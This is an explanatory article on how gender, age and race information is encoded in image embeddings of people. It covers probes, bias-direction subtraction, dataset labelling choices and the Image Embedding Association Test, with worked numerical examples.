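# Measuring and removing gender, age and other attribute bias in image embeddings of people

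## What an image embedding records about the people in a picture

An image embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long, that represents a picture. A trained neural network, called the encoder, computes this list from the pixels. Other software then works with the list instead of the picture. Photo search, face verification and automated X-ray reading can all work this way.

An embedding of a picture of a person usually holds more information than the intended task needs. The embedding of a face is often enough to tell whether the person looks male or female and roughly how old they look, even if nobody built the encoder for that. Gender, age and race are protected attributes, meaning traits on which a system's results should not improperly depend. In image data, the attribute is nearly always a label for how the person looks to others. Many studies also reduce it to two values,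 which Thong and Snoek (2021) admit is a simplification in *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*. Researchers measure how much of the attribute an embedding holds, then try to remove it while keeping the task content, which is the information the intended task needs.

### Comparing two embeddings

An embedding of d numbers is a vector, an arrow from the origin to a point in d-dimensional space. The face recognition network FaceNet outputs 128 numbers, and ArcFace, another face recognition network, outputs 512. DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, outputs between 384 and 1,536, depending on the version.

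The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Here v · w is the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and w, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, v = (2, 1) and w = (−0.4, −2.2) both have length √5, and v · w = −0.8 − 2.2 = −3, so their cosine is −3/(√5 · √5) = −0.6. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to v · w.

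A face verification system accepts two photographs as the same person when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of one person. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, applied this test to a range of general encoders with no extra training. With the threshold set to accept 1% of the pairs showing different people, the best encoder, an open version of CLIP, accepted 96.77% of the pairs showing the same person on a standard set of web photographs. The large version of DINOv2 accepted 31.30%. Encoders therefore differ a lot in how much they record about a face, and much of the difference comes from how they were trained.

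### Kinds of encoder

Four kinds come up again and again in this work:

- Image classifiers sort pictures into fixed classes. The early layers turn the picture into features and a last part, the head, turns the features into a class. Without the head, the features serve as an embedding.
- Face recognition networks such as ArcFace learn from many labelled photographs of each person. Training pulls photographs of one person together and pushes those of different people apart.
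- Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 learn without labels. In DINO, its predecessor, one network has to match the output of another when the two receive differently altered views of the same picture.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from pictures with text. As *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) describes it, training on 400 million image-text pairs brings matching pictures and texts together in one shared space and pushes mismatched ones apart. A user can therefore compare a picture directly with a sentence, such as "the face of a woman".

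### Why gender and age are in there

The standard test is a probe, a classifier trained on embeddings to predict the protected attribute. Leakage is how well the probe does compared with chance. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained one network to predict 113 attributes from face recognition embeddings. On photographs of celebrities, its balanced accuracy for the label "male" was 98.9% from FaceNet embeddings and 98.4% from ArcFace embeddings. For "young", it was 85.5% and 83.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each group, so guessing scores 50%. Beards, hair colour and glasses were also easy to predict, although a recognition system is supposed to ignore them.

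Results for CLIP are similar. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that a linear probe predicted gender with 96.5% accuracy and age group with 63.8% accuracy on faces that the FairFace dataset labels White. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) reports 96.16% and 60.13% for FairFace with an equally simple classifier. The age scores look low partly because the probe has to choose among several age brackets.

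Gender and age can be detected in embeddings without a probe. *Feature Representation in Deep Metric Embeddings* (2021) describes a test in which an algorithm split face recognition embeddings into two clusters without seeing any attribute labels. The clusters matched male and female at 99.3% and young and old at 94.1%, though each test used only 100 images.

A network can encode gender without being trained to predict it, partly because the pixels contain a lot of information about gender and training removes it only slowly. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, estimated how much the features of two face recognition networks reveal about identity, sex, age and the sideways angle of the head. Identity scored lowest in the raw image and the early layers. In the final layer, the identity score rose during training, while the other scores peaked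 early and then fell at very uneven rates. The score for head angle dropped from 1.13 to 0.59 between 25,000 and 200,000 training steps, while the score for age fell only from 1.22 at 50,000 steps to 1.19 at 200,000.

Dhar and colleagues conclude from the slow decline that sex and age help to identify people and head angle does not. That seems right for sex. For age, they caution that most photographs in their test set were taken within a short period, so a person's age is partly a proxy for their identity.

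*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) adds a strict argument that a face recognition embedding that perfectly records identity must also record gender. R is the embedding, Y is the person's identity and C is the gender label. If R determines Y, and each person has one label, then R also determines C. In terms of entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, H(C | R) = 0. An embedding free of gender would need H(C | R) = H(C), which is above zero whenever both labels occur, so no embedding can meet both conditions.

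Other encoders learn to record these attributes for different reasons. CLIP has to distinguish captions with "father" from captions with "mother", as Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLIP the Bias*. An image classifier can improve its predictions by using any cue that correlates with a class in its training pictures. Thong and Snoek showed this with colour instead of people. They trained an ordinary classifier, without colour labels, on pictures in which some classes were mostly grey and others mostly coloured. Its features still separated grey from coloured pictures along one main direction.

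Self-supervised encoders are trained without captions or class labels, but their embeddings still record attributes such as sex. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fed chest X-rays to DINOv2, which is not a medical model, and a linear probe predicted the patient's sex from the embeddings with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary training does not penalise an encoder for keeping such information.

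### Subtracting a direction

Gender information is spread across the embedding's 512 numbers, so it makes more sense to look for a direction in the space than for a single number. *SensitiveNets* (2019) reports an experiment that deleted features from the embeddings of a face verification network and trained a new gender classifier on the rest. The classifier still worked well with only 10% of the features remaining.

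A bias direction is a vector b of length 1 along which the embeddings of two groups' images differ. There are several ways to estimate it. For example, let b = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and let v = (2, 1) be the embedding of an image.

- The projection length is v · b = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. It tells how far v reaches along b, and it can serve as the image's bias score.
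- The part of v that lies along b is 2.0 × b = (1.2, 1.6).
- Subtracting that part leaves (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).
- The remainder is perpendicular to b, since 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0. Its bias score is zero.

In general the new embedding is v − (v · b) b.

The earlier vector w = (−0.4, −2.2) has a projection length of −0.24 − 1.76 = −2.0, so it sits as far along b as v does, but in the opposite direction. Subtracting the projection leaves (−0.4, −2.2) + (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), the same remainder as for v. The cosine between the two images' embeddings therefore rises from −0.6 to 1. This is the desired result if the pictures differed along b only because of gender. If one of the people was also holding a stethoscope, and stethoscopes shift an embedding along b too, the subtraction has also removed that difference. The loss looks drastic here because there are only two dimensions,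 whereas the same subtraction in a 512-dimensional space leaves 511.

The method was first developed for word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the differences between female and male words in word2vec contain a gender direction, and they proposed removing it after training. Thong and Snoek applied the same reasoning to image classifiers. Because a photograph of a man has no direct counterpart, as "he" has in "she", the direction has to come from whole groups of labelled pictures.

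### Three things that go by the name of bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three properties of an embedding or of a system built on it, and each calls for its own measure:

- leakage: a probe can read the attribute from the embedding;
- association: the embedding ties a group to an unrelated concept, for instance men to cars;
- an outcome gap: the system treats groups differently, say by making more errors on one of them.

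It is tempting to treat these as one problem seen from three sides. They do come apart, though.

Embeddings can leak gender without associating it with a profession. Suppose four people have the embeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number is 1 for men and −1 for women and the second is 1 for surgeons and −1 for everyone else. A probe can predict gender perfectly from the first number. But the second number averages zero for both men and women, so gender is not associated with being a surgeon, and a search for surgeons returns one man and one woman.

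An attribute can be easier to predict from an embedding than another and still produce a smaller gap in diagnostic errors. Askari and Golnari trained diagnostic classifiers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, and measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels ill patients healthy. On the CheXpert dataset, a probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 1.00, but the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes was near zero. The AUROC for age was lower, at 0.90, yet the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 0.136 higher than for the largest age group.

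Association can weaken without any change in leakage. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues rebalanced CLIP's training data, which weakened the ties between gender and occupations, but they found no statistically significant change in how well the models distinguished "man" from "woman". Association can also appear in pictures that show no people. The same researchers had CLIP models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of mostly object photographs, few of which show people. A model without such ties would give both words equal probability on average. The trained models favored one word, and training on more data did not eliminate the imbalance. If the embeddings are used only to sort photographs of cars by make, this association creates no outcome gap either, because no person gets a worse result.

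Öztürk and colleagues found an outcome gap with almost no leakage. Their method changes ArcFace embeddings so that gender is hard to predict from them. In one setting, the accuracy of the best of several probes fell from 96.0% to 57.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Verification still wrongly rejected women more often than men, with false non-match rates of 7.8% and 4.5%. This gap doesn't involve an association between gender and an unrelated concept, because the system only compares faces with other faces.

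The likely explanation is that leakage depends on where a single embedding lies, whereas a false non-match depends on the distance between two embeddings of the same person. If two photographs of the same man always had a cosine similarity of 0.8 and two of the same woman 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would reject every matching pair of photographs of women. And if men and women were also scattered evenly over the same space, a classifier still couldn't predict gender from a single embedding.

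### Fairness and privacy

People remove attributes from embeddings for two purposes, and the purposes set different standards.

Privacy concerns what a stranger could learn from the stored embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues argue that people who provide a face for recognition have not agreed to have anything else inferred from it. Some of what could be inferred, such as ethnic origin, is a special category of personal data under European law. A privacy test has to be strict, because anyone who steals a file of embeddings can try any classifier on it. Öztürk and colleagues therefore train several kinds of attacker and count only the most successful. Even then, a failed attack proves little, because, as Terhörst and colleagues note, the pattern may be too complex for that classifier or there may be too little training data. The protection also covers only people for whom the attacker has no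 labelled embedding, since a good match to a labelled embedding reveals the attribute too.

Fairness concerns how a system affects people, and the goal is a small gap in outcomes between groups, such as equal error rates at the same threshold. An attribute that can be read from an embedding is harmless in itself if nothing improper follows from it, and it may even be necessary. A photo search that could no longer distinguish "mother" from "father" would ignore gender but return worse results.

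A removal can therefore succeed for one purpose and fail for the other. Askari and Golnari removed what linear probes could read of sex, race and age from the embeddings of BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell from 0.167 to 0.054, a large gain in fairness. A small neural network could still read sex from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.794, down from 0.914, which is poor protection against a thief. (They also tested privacy in another sense, whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data, and there the removal made practically no difference.)

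## Choosing the pictures and labels that define the attribute

A gender direction comes from two groups of pictures, one labelled male and one labelled female, and it captures whatever differs between the groups on average. If most of the men wear neckties and few of the women do, the direction captures neckties as well as gender. Probes and tests of whether the bias was removed rely on the same kind of labels, so the choice of pictures and labels affects every later result.

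The choice of pictures can even reverse a finding. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested software that detects people in photographs. It was more accurate for people with darker skin on their own dataset, FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older dataset from Meta. Accuracy also depended on pose and on how much of the body was visible. When the researchers kept only FHIBE pictures with most of the body in view, one of the detectors showed no statistically significant difference between skin tones.

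### Six common datasets

IMDB-WIKI is the largest of the six. In *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool collected photographs of actors from IMDb and of other people from Wikipedia. They copied gender from the profiles and computed age from the date of birth and the date of the photograph. They assumed that a picture with a single face shows the owner of the profile, and they do not guarantee that the ages are correct. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *FP-Age* that when a picture showed several people, the face detector favoured large, frontal, middle-aged faces. A middle-aged person's face can therefore be labelled with the age of a young actor in the same picture.

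In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) cleaned part of IMDB-WIKI by running a commercial gender and age estimator on 150,000 pictures and keeping the 60,000 for which it roughly agreed with the labels. This raised the accuracy of a gender classifier trained and tested on the pictures from 75% to 99%. Better labels probably explain most of the gain, but the filter also removes people whose gender is hard for software to estimate from their looks, which makes the remaining pictures easier to classify.

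UTKFace is not fully independent of IMDB-WIKI. AICIP, the group that distributes UTKFace, estimated age, gender and race with an algorithm called DEX, and a human annotator checked the results. Rothe and colleagues had trained DEX on IMDB-WIKI, their collection of celebrity pictures, so the two datasets may share errors.

CelebA has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, according to the University of Central Florida's page on *CelebA*. Each picture has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male" and "Young". Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that the documentation contains little information about who assigned the labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports a manual check of samples, in which 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels were wrong. For "Bald", 43.4% of the positive labels were wrong, perhaps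 because nobody had defined the word clearly.

For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) asked three crowd workers to label the race, gender and age of each face, and accepted a label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, they asked three more, and they discarded the face if those disagreed too. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces where the model and the workers differed. The discarded faces were presumably the ambiguous ones, so these attributes may look easier to separate in FairFace than in an ordinary photo collection.

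*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) uses pictures of whole scenes. The trained annotators hired to label the people in them came from six regions of the world and were allowed to answer that they could not determine an attribute. As a result, 11% of the people have no gender label and 21% have no age label.

Unlike in the other five, the people in FHIBE submitted pictures of themselves, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw their consent at any time. Collecting pictures this way is expensive. Xiang and colleagues put the average cost at $10.75 per image, not counting about $450,000 in fixed costs.

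| Dataset | Size | Source of gender and age labels | Terms of use | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI | 523,051 images | Profiles and dates | Academic research | Wrong faces and dates; women younger than men |
| CelebA | 202,599 images | Undocumented | Non-commercial research | Celebrities only; "Young" tied to makeup |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 faces | DEX, with a human check | Non-commercial research | Possible errors from DEX |
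| FairFace | 108,501 faces | Crowd workers, with a model-assisted recheck | Mostly Creative Commons photographs | Ambiguous faces missing |
| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Trained annotators | Evaluation only | 67% male-presenting, 21% female-presenting |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | The people themselves | Evaluation and work on bias | Few older people, no children |

A Creative Commons licence sets out what a user may do with a photograph but, as Xiang and colleagues point out, does not address the privacy of the person in it.

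Estimating a bias direction resembles training, so the datasets' terms of use need a careful reading. Gustafson and colleagues prohibit any training on FACET's annotations. FHIBE's terms also prohibit training but make an exception for methods that detect or reduce bias, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. They also forbid predicting the gender or race of the people in the pictures, which is what a gender or race probe does. Anyone who wants to train a gender probe on FHIBE should first ask its publisher, Sony AI.

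### Crops, scenes and pairs

The labelled pictures should resemble what the system receives in use, such as cropped faces for face verification or whole scenes for photo search. In a scene, both the person and the place affect the embedding. When Xiang and colleagues masked the people in FHIBE pictures, CLIP got better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. The dimensions that encode gender can also differ between FairFace's cropped faces and FACET's scenes.

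Cropping a photograph removes most of the setting, but it also removes clothing and can make a label wrong. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* suggests that some errors in labels such as "wearing necklace" may have arisen because the original annotators saw the full photograph, while the checkers saw only the crop. FHIBE includes both full scenes and crops of the same people, so a user can estimate a direction from each.

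Another choice is between random groups and matched pairs. With random groups, differences in pose or light that are unrelated to gender add noise to the estimated direction but average out with enough pictures, while systematic differences between the groups remain. Pairing each picture with one that differs only in the attribute removes both kinds of difference, to the extent that the pictures match in everything else.

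Real pairs exist for age, since the same person can be photographed years apart. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic, 2020) presents KANFace, which has 41,036 pictures of 1,045 public figures at different ages, about 39 per person. The difference between two pictures of the same person can't come from identity, and it rarely comes from gender or race. However, the picture at the younger age is always the earlier one, so if cameras improved in between, the "age" difference includes that improvement too.

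For gender, closely matched pairs of pictures usually have to be synthetic. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pairs from an image generator that keeps two pictures alike except for gender, with 5,000 pictures for each gender. Subtracting one embedding from the other then cancels most of what the background, pose and light contribute. If the generator adds long hair and lipstick whenever it turns a man into a woman, however, those count as gender too. Synthetic pictures may also differ from the photographs the encoder processes in use.

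### What the labels mean

The labels in CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and FACET were estimated from a person's appearance by someone else or by an algorithm. The gender label in IMDB-WIKI comes from a public profile, and the one in FHIBE comes from the pronouns people gave for themselves.

Perceived gender is usually the better label for estimating a bias direction, because the encoder's only input is the pixels. Self-reported gender is better for finding out which people a system serves badly. The two labels can differ for the same person. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP often got gender wrong for people whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, such as people with he/him pronouns and long hair. Using CLIP's predictions as labels would have put many of them in the wrong group.

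The choice of label also limits how accurate any probe can be. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) explains this for age. Apparent age is by definition the average answer that observers would give, so the picture contains everything needed to predict it without error. But even someone who has studied the picture can't be certain of the person's real age. So if a probe predicts real age less accurately than apparent age, the embedding hasn't necessarily lost any information.

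Binary gender labels leave some people out. In CelebA, everyone who is not labeled "Male" counts as female. FACET's annotators could choose a third answer, but they chose it for only 95 of about 50,000 people, too few to estimate a reliable direction. If a study drops these people and the thousands whose gender the annotators could not determine, its results apply only to people who are easy to classify.

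Age is continuous, so each study has to choose where "old" begins. FairFace has nine age bins, from 0–2 to 70 and over. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) merges them into young (0–19), adult (20–49) and old (50 and over). FACET's groups are under 25, 25 to 65 and over 65, so a 55-year-old is old in the 2025 paper but middle-aged in FACET. FairFace's labels can't reproduce FACET's groups, because 25 and 65 fall inside its bins. A "young" group that ends at 19 consists largely of children, so a direction from young to old would partly capture the difference between children and adults. It is best to keep exact ages where a dataset has them.

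Race has the same problem, and it has no natural scale. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled race because skin colour varies with the light and cannot distinguish, for example, East Asian from White faces. Gustafson and colleagues recorded skin tone but not race, arguing that race is not visually salient and that misclassifying people can distress them. Xiang and colleagues asked for ancestry, which they consider more stable than racial categories that vary by country. They found much larger performance gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by either alone, so neither can replace the other.

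Any such category can hide differences within it. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides "Indian", one of FairFace's seven groups, by India's 28 states and 8 union territories, with 100 male and 100 female faces for each, 7,200 in all. When CLIP and similar encoders ranked these faces by similarity to phrases such as "Indian person", a few states, among them Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat, dominated the top 500, an imbalance that a test treating Indians as one group cannot detect.

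IndicFairFace also has faults. The state label usually comes from a person's birthplace on Wikidata, which is only a rough guide to how people from that state look. Where Wikimedia had too few pictures, Mohsin and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "Mizoram man face". Kärkkäinen and Joo had avoided keyword searches because they may return stereotypical faces or celebrities. Where there were still too few pictures, Mohsin and colleagues added flipped, rotated or recoloured copies, so not all 7,200 pictures are different photographs. A larger version with 14,400 images adds more recoloured copies but no new people.

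### When the gender difference contains age

If the men in a sample are older than the women, the difference between their average embeddings includes age. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the second is 1 for old people and 0 for young people. The sample contains 100 women, 30 of them old, and 100 men, 80 of them old.

| Sample | Young women | Old women | Young men | Old men | Average woman | Average man | Difference |
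|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before balancing | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 | (0, 0.3) | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.5) |
| After balancing | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | (0, 0.6) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |

Before balancing, the difference is (1, 0.5). Dividing it by its length, √1.25 ≈ 1.118, gives the bias direction (0.894, 0.447). An old woman, at (0, 1), then has a bias score of 0.45. Her age alone puts her halfway between a young woman's 0 and a young man's 0.89. After balancing, the direction is (1, 0), and every woman scores 0 and every man 1. This only requires the groups to have the same proportion of young and old people, not equal numbers of each.

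Balancing discards half the pictures here. To keep all 200, we can instead use weighting, where we average the young men and the old men separately, give both averages equal weight, and do the same for the women. The difference is again (1, 0). But the 20 young men now determine half of the men's average, so a few odd pictures among them affect the result more.

The effect is large in practice. Alvi and colleagues found that the women in their cleaned IMDB pictures were younger than the men. To exaggerate this difference, they trained one gender classifier on women up to 30 and men over 40, and another on women over 40 and men up to 30. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in every age group, the classifiers reached only 70% and 62% accuracy. The first often classified older people as male and younger people as female.

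A dataset can be balanced on only a few attributes at a time. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine images or fewer. Kärkkäinen and Joo accept that nobody can balance every combination of attributes in everyday photographs. Their dataset, FairFace, is balanced mainly by race. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged its ages into five groups, which were uneven in size.

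Some attributes are so closely tied to gender that balancing them is questionable. Park and He found a correlation of −0.79 between "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" in CelebA, so a sample in which as many men as women wear lipstick would contain very unusual men or very unusual women. For most purposes it makes more sense to treat lipstick as part of how gender looks and to balance age, which is a separate trait. In Park and He's cluster analysis, "Young" was grouped with makeup, lipstick and earrings, while "Male" was grouped with grey hair and neckties, so an age direction from CelebA should come from samples with the same share of men among the young and the old.

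### What to record

Hutiri and Hoag's datasheet is a good model, since it gives the origin of every label in FHIBE. To repeat an estimate, another person needs:

- the dataset, its version and the download date (FHIBE changes when people withdraw);
- the identifiers of the pictures used, and the rule for leaving others out;
- who assigned each label, and what question they answered;
- the age cut-offs and any merged categories;
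- the number of pictures and of different people in each combination of gender, age and race, before and after balancing, with any weights and the random seed;
- the face detector, crop margin and image size;
- for synthetic pictures, the generator, prompts and seeds, and for altered copies, the changes made.

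## Measuring how strong the bias is

Measures of leakage, association and outcome gaps are easy to compute once the pictures have labels, but they are harder to interpret because most depend on the chosen pictures, words and cut-offs.

### Leakage

To measure leakage, a tester trains a probe on some of the labelled embeddings and counts its correct predictions on the rest. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and predicts "man" if the sum exceeds a threshold and "woman" if it doesn't. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also use nonlinear combinations of the numbers.

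Some information about an attribute exists only in nonlinear combinations of an embedding's numbers. Suppose two men have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the men from the women, so the best linear probe gets three of the four right. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two numbers gets all four right, because the product is 1 for the men and −1 for the women. Because a linear probe can miss such information, researchers who have tried to remove an attribute test for it with several kinds of probe.

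The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on men and women. If the test set has 90 men and 10 women, a probe that always predicts "man" has 90% plain accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. With K groups, the chance level is 1/K, which is about 14% for FairFace's seven racial groups and 11% for its nine age bins.

A linear probe on 512 numbers can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 513 pictures, so high accuracy on a training set that small doesn't show that the embeddings encode gender. If the same person appears in both the training and test sets, the probe may recognise the person rather than the gender. Accuracy is also noisy on small test sets. A probe that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 pictures, compared with 49% to 51% on 10,000.

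Some measures need no probe. The centroid distance is the length of the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. The Fisher discriminant ratio also accounts for how widely each group is scattered. Along a single direction, it is (m₁ − m₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the groups' averages and σ₁² and σ₂² their variances. These measures tend to rise and fall with the probe's score. In an experiment with face pictures in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers made the training labels increasingly biased by gender. The Fisher ratio rose from 0.35 to 3.10 and the centroid distance from 7.54 to 19.04, and the linear probe's score rose too. The centroid distance is the least suitable for comparing encoders, because it doubles when all of an encoder's numbers double.

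Gender can also leak from a classifier's output, or even from the correct labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, define a measure for each:

- Dataset leakage, λ_D, is the share of pictures for which a classifier guesses the person's gender correctly from the true task labels alone, such as the list of objects in the picture.
- Model leakage, λ_M, is the same share when the classifier sees a trained model's predictions instead of the true labels.

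Wang and colleagues train and test their gender classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%. If most pictures labelled "necktie" show men, a classifier can predict gender from the labels alone, and dataset leakage is above 50%. They treat each score as a lower bound, since a better classifier might predict gender more accurately.

### The Image Embedding Association Test

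The standard measure of association is adapted from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort words or pictures quickly. Most people are faster when flowers are grouped with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) applied the same method to image embeddings.

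The test needs four sets of pictures. X and Y show the two groups, for instance men and women, and A and B show the two concepts, for instance careers and families. The score of a picture w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size d is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

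d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

For example, if a picture of a man has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career pictures and 0.20 with the family pictures, its score is 0.10. Let the second man score 0.06, and the two women 0.02 and −0.02. The men average 0.08 and the women 0, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.052, so d = 0.08 / 0.052 = 1.55. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. (This uses the sample standard deviation, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies. Software that divides by n instead of n − 1 gives 1.79, so it is worth checking before comparing two papers.)

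A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It pools the pictures of men and women, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and each time subtracts the sum of one group's scores from the sum of the other's. Four pictures allow only six splits:

| Scores in the first group | Scores in the second group | Difference of the sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 (the real split) | 0.02, −0.02 | 0.16 |
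| 0.10, 0.02 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06, 0.02 | 0.10, −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, 0.02 | −0.08 |
| 0.02, −0.02 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.16 |

The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one, here 1/6 or about 0.17. With four pictures it cannot be lower, however strong the association is, because the share always includes the real split. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) computes it this way. Steed and Caliskan's formula counts only strictly larger differences, so it would give a p-value of zero here, which can't be right for four pictures. The lowest possible p-value falls to 0.05 with three pictures per group (20 splits) and to 0.014 with four per group (70 splits).

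### What the test has found

Steed and Caliskan tried to replicate 15 human biases on two encoders that had learned from ImageNet without labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel of a picture, and SimCLRv2 by matching altered views of the same picture. Eight of the biases appeared in at least one encoder:

| Groups | Concepts | Pictures per group | d for iGPT | d for SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
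| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men, women | Career, family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men, women | Science, liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Other people, Arab Muslims | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| White people, Black people | Tools, weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| White people, Black people | Tools, modern weapons | 6 | 0.88 | 1.28* |
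| Thin people, fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |

An asterisk marks p below 0.05. A positive d means the encoder associates the first group with the first concept, as people tend to do.

The other seven tests, including those for age, disability and race, showed no significant bias, but they had only four to nine pictures per group and could easily have missed a bias. In the race test, for example, which had six pictures per group, iGPT seemed to associate Black people with pleasant things (d = −0.62, not significant). When Steed and Caliskan used a new set with 40 pictures per group, the association was in the opposite direction (d = 1.16, p < 0.001).

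False alarms were about as common as they should be. In 1,000 tests on randomly shuffled flower and insect pictures, 10.3% gave a p-value below 0.1 and 1.2% a p-value below 0.01.

Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 such tests on each of 11 self-supervised encoders that shared an architecture and training pictures and differed mainly in their training task. Contrastive encoders, which learn to place altered views of the same picture close together, showed the most biases, between 8 and 12 each at a threshold of p < 0.01. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 per encoder, too few to explain these counts. An encoder trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated showed none. More accurate encoders did not reliably show more biases. One of the least accurate, which had learned to predict the relative position of two patches of a picture, was among the most biased.

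In most encoders, the combined strength of the biases was lowest around the third and fourth of the network's five blocks and rose again in the fifth. For one encoder, the combined strength differed by 9% between the fifth block and the final output, while accuracy on ImageNet differed by only 0.01 percentage points. Someone using that encoder could therefore take embeddings from the less biased of the two layers with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy.

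However, Sirotkin and colleagues also found many "biases" in an untrained network with random weights. For 13 of these, they scrambled the pixels of the pictures for two of the concepts, which left only their colours and brightness. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. The likely reason is that the pleasant pictures tend to be brighter than the unpleasant ones, just as photographs of light skin are brighter than photographs of dark skin. An association between skin colour and pleasantness in a trained encoder may have the same cause, so it is a good idea to run every test on an untrained copy of the network as well.

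*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) objects that counting biases ignores their direction. It tested six vision transformers, a newer type of encoder, and all six associated men with careers and women with families. On other tests, the direction of the bias differed between encoders. DINO associated pleasant things more with European Americans than with Native Americans (d = 0.84), while MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, did the reverse (d = −1.15). MAE also scored −1.15 on the flower and insect test, which would mean that it associates pleasant things more with insects than with flowers. Steed and Caliskan included that test as a check, because nearly everyone prefers flowers. MAE's score seems more likely to show that the test doesn't work well on its embeddings than that it learned this association.

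### Weaknesses of the effect size

Most criticism of the effect size comes from research on word embeddings, but it applies to pictures too because the formula is the same.

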